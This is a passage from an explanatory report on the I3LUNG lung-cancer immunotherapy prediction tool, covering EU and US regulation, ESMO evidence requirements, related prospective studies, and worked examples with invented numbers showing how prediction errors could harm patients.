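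An AI device that needs this review also counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Its developer must manage risks, document the training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, still before the I3LUNG tool is likely to reach clinics. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of these duties would apply to them only through device law. The Act specifically mentions the danger that users will rely too much on a system's output. Such overreliance could be a problem for the I3LUNG tool, because doctors in the study followed the model's wrong advice almost as often as its right advice.

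US law exempts some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let doctors check the basis of its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The multimodal model doesn't qualify because it analyses CT scans and slides. The clinical-and-blood model might qualify, although its SHAP charts only show how much each input counted towards a forecast, which isn't enough to establish whether the forecast is sound.

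If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the tool as a device, the route depends on the tool's risk and whether a similar device is already on the market. A developer can show that the tool is equivalent to an existing device, apply through the "De Novo" route for new devices of low or moderate risk, or seek full premarket approval for a high-risk device. In 2025 the FDA used the De Novo route for ArteraAI Prostate, software that forecasts prostate cancer outcomes using biopsy images. The agency can also approve planned updates in advance, which would suit a model that needs recalibrating for different hospitals.

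ESMO published its own requirements for AI-based biomarkers in 2025, as professional guidance without legal force. Under these requirements, software that automates an existing test, such as counting stained cells, needs less evidence than software that forecasts outcomes in a new way, as I3LUNG does. The requirements also distinguish prognostic tools from predictive ones, for which randomised trials provide the best evidence. I3LUNG has no such evidence yet, since nobody has published an interaction test of its model.

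The table compares the main things that regulators and ESMO look for with what Prelaj and colleagues have published.

| Requirement | Published evidence for the clinical-and-blood model |
|---|---|
| Outcomes measured in a standard way | Met: RECIST response and overall survival |
| Accuracy in patients kept out of training | Met, with moderate AUCs of 0.69 to 0.74 in the main test set |
| Accuracy at outside hospitals | One hospital, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.72 |
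| Correct probabilities at each site | Intercept re-fitted at the five training hospitals only |
| Similar performance across patient groups | Audited, but with too few patients to rule out moderate gaps |
| Safe use by doctors | One experiment, in which doctors often accepted wrong advice |
| Benefit to patients | Not tested |

How much evidence the developers need depends partly on what they claim the tool does. VHIO says the tool is meant to recommend tailored treatments, but the published model only forecasts outcomes. To claim that it helps doctors discuss a patient's outlook, the developers would need to show that it is well calibrated at many hospitals. If they claim that it picks the better treatment, they would also need evidence that patients who follow its advice do better.

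### Other prospective studies

DEEP-Lung-IV is the closest comparison. Chakrabarti and Lee describe it as an observational study of more than 4,000 patients receiving immunotherapy as their first treatment for NSCLC. It aims to validate a model that combines clinical data, pathology and pretreatment CT scans. In a pilot with 63 patients, a logistic regression predicted response at the first assessment with an AUC of 0.85. Even if half of those patients responded, the margin of error would be about ±0.10, and I3LUNG's early multimodal models scored just as high before they were tested on new patients. The full study is large enough to give a much clearer answer about scans than I3LUNG could with its 400 patients who had both types of image.

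AI-HOPE is gathering clinical data and scans from patients on first-line immunotherapy at 21 centres. When Lung Summit described it, the study had recruited 920 patients, 621 with usable baseline scans, and had not yet reported any accuracy results. Its researchers also plan to predict serious side effects, which the published I3LUNG models don't do. Such predictions would help doctors decide whether to add chemotherapy.

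Prelaj is also the contact for APOLLO 11, an Italian study designed to include about 1,000 past and 200 new patients on immunotherapy or targeted drugs, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The Milan patients with EGFR mutations in I3LUNG's comparison groups came from APOLLO 11. Chakrabarti and Lee report that in earlier-stage disease, LC-NICER, a system based on repeated scans, predicted the effect of treatment given before surgery 10 percentage points more accurately than PD-L1 testing.

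None of these projects randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without guidance from an AI score. They can show which models predict outcomes well, but I3LUNG's planned trial would test whether acting on the predictions helps patients.

### Leaving out chemotherapy when PD-L1 is high

If doctors used the tool to decide which patients with high PD-L1 can skip chemotherapy, wrong predictions could harm patients in two ways. If the prediction is too optimistic, a patient who needed chemotherapy goes without it, and the cancer may grow so fast that they become too ill for a second treatment. If it is too pessimistic, a patient who would have done well on immunotherapy alone also gets chemotherapy, which carries a risk of infection, nausea, fatigue and kidney damage.

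The next example uses invented numbers. Of 100 patients with high PD-L1, immunotherapy alone would control the disease in 60. Another 20 would need chemotherapy as well, and in the last 20 the cancer would progress on either treatment. A model trained on immunotherapy outcomes has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50 for disease control, and doctors add chemotherapy whenever it predicts progression.

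| Policy | Missed chemotherapy they needed | Had chemotherapy without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immunotherapy alone for everyone | 20 | 0 |
| Immunotherapy with chemotherapy for everyone | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the model | 10 | 22 |

The model predicts progression for 12 of the 60 patients who would do well on immunotherapy alone and for half of the other 40. The best policy depends on how much worse it is to miss necessary chemotherapy than to have it needlessly. If missing it is k times as bad, the total harm is 20k if everyone gets immunotherapy alone, 80 if everyone gets the combination, and 10k + 22 if treatment follows the model. Following the model is best when k is between 2.2 and 5.8. Immunotherapy alone is best below that range, and the combination is best above it.

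This assumes that the model is equally good at identifying patients whom chemotherapy would help and those whom it wouldn't. A mainly prognostic model might be better at identifying the second group, because they are the most ill. Suppose it predicts progression for 15 of the 20 patients whom neither treatment helps but for only 5 of the 20 whom chemotherapy would help. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but 15 patients miss chemotherapy that would have helped them and 27 have it without benefit, so the harm is 15k + 27. Following the model does less harm than immunotherapy alone only if k is above 5.4, and less harm than the combination only if k is below about 3.5. No value of k meets both conditions, so one of those two policies is always better than following the model.

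Two equally accurate models can therefore differ completely in how useful they are for this decision. The French PERSEE trial set out to compare immunotherapy with and without chemotherapy in patients with high PD-L1, so its records would be good for testing the I3LUNG score.

The tool's other proposed use is to flag patients likely to die within six months for more intensive treatment, a clinical trial or comfort care. The forecast doesn't help a doctor choose among these very different options. It would also often be wrong. The simpler model had an AUC of 0.69 for this outcome in the test set, which is typical of a model with a sensitivity of about 0.60 for early deaths and a specificity of about 0.67. If 30 of 100 patients die within six months, such a model would flag 18 of them along with 23 who live longer. Any of those 23 who gave up immunotherapy because of the forecast could lose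 months or years of life.
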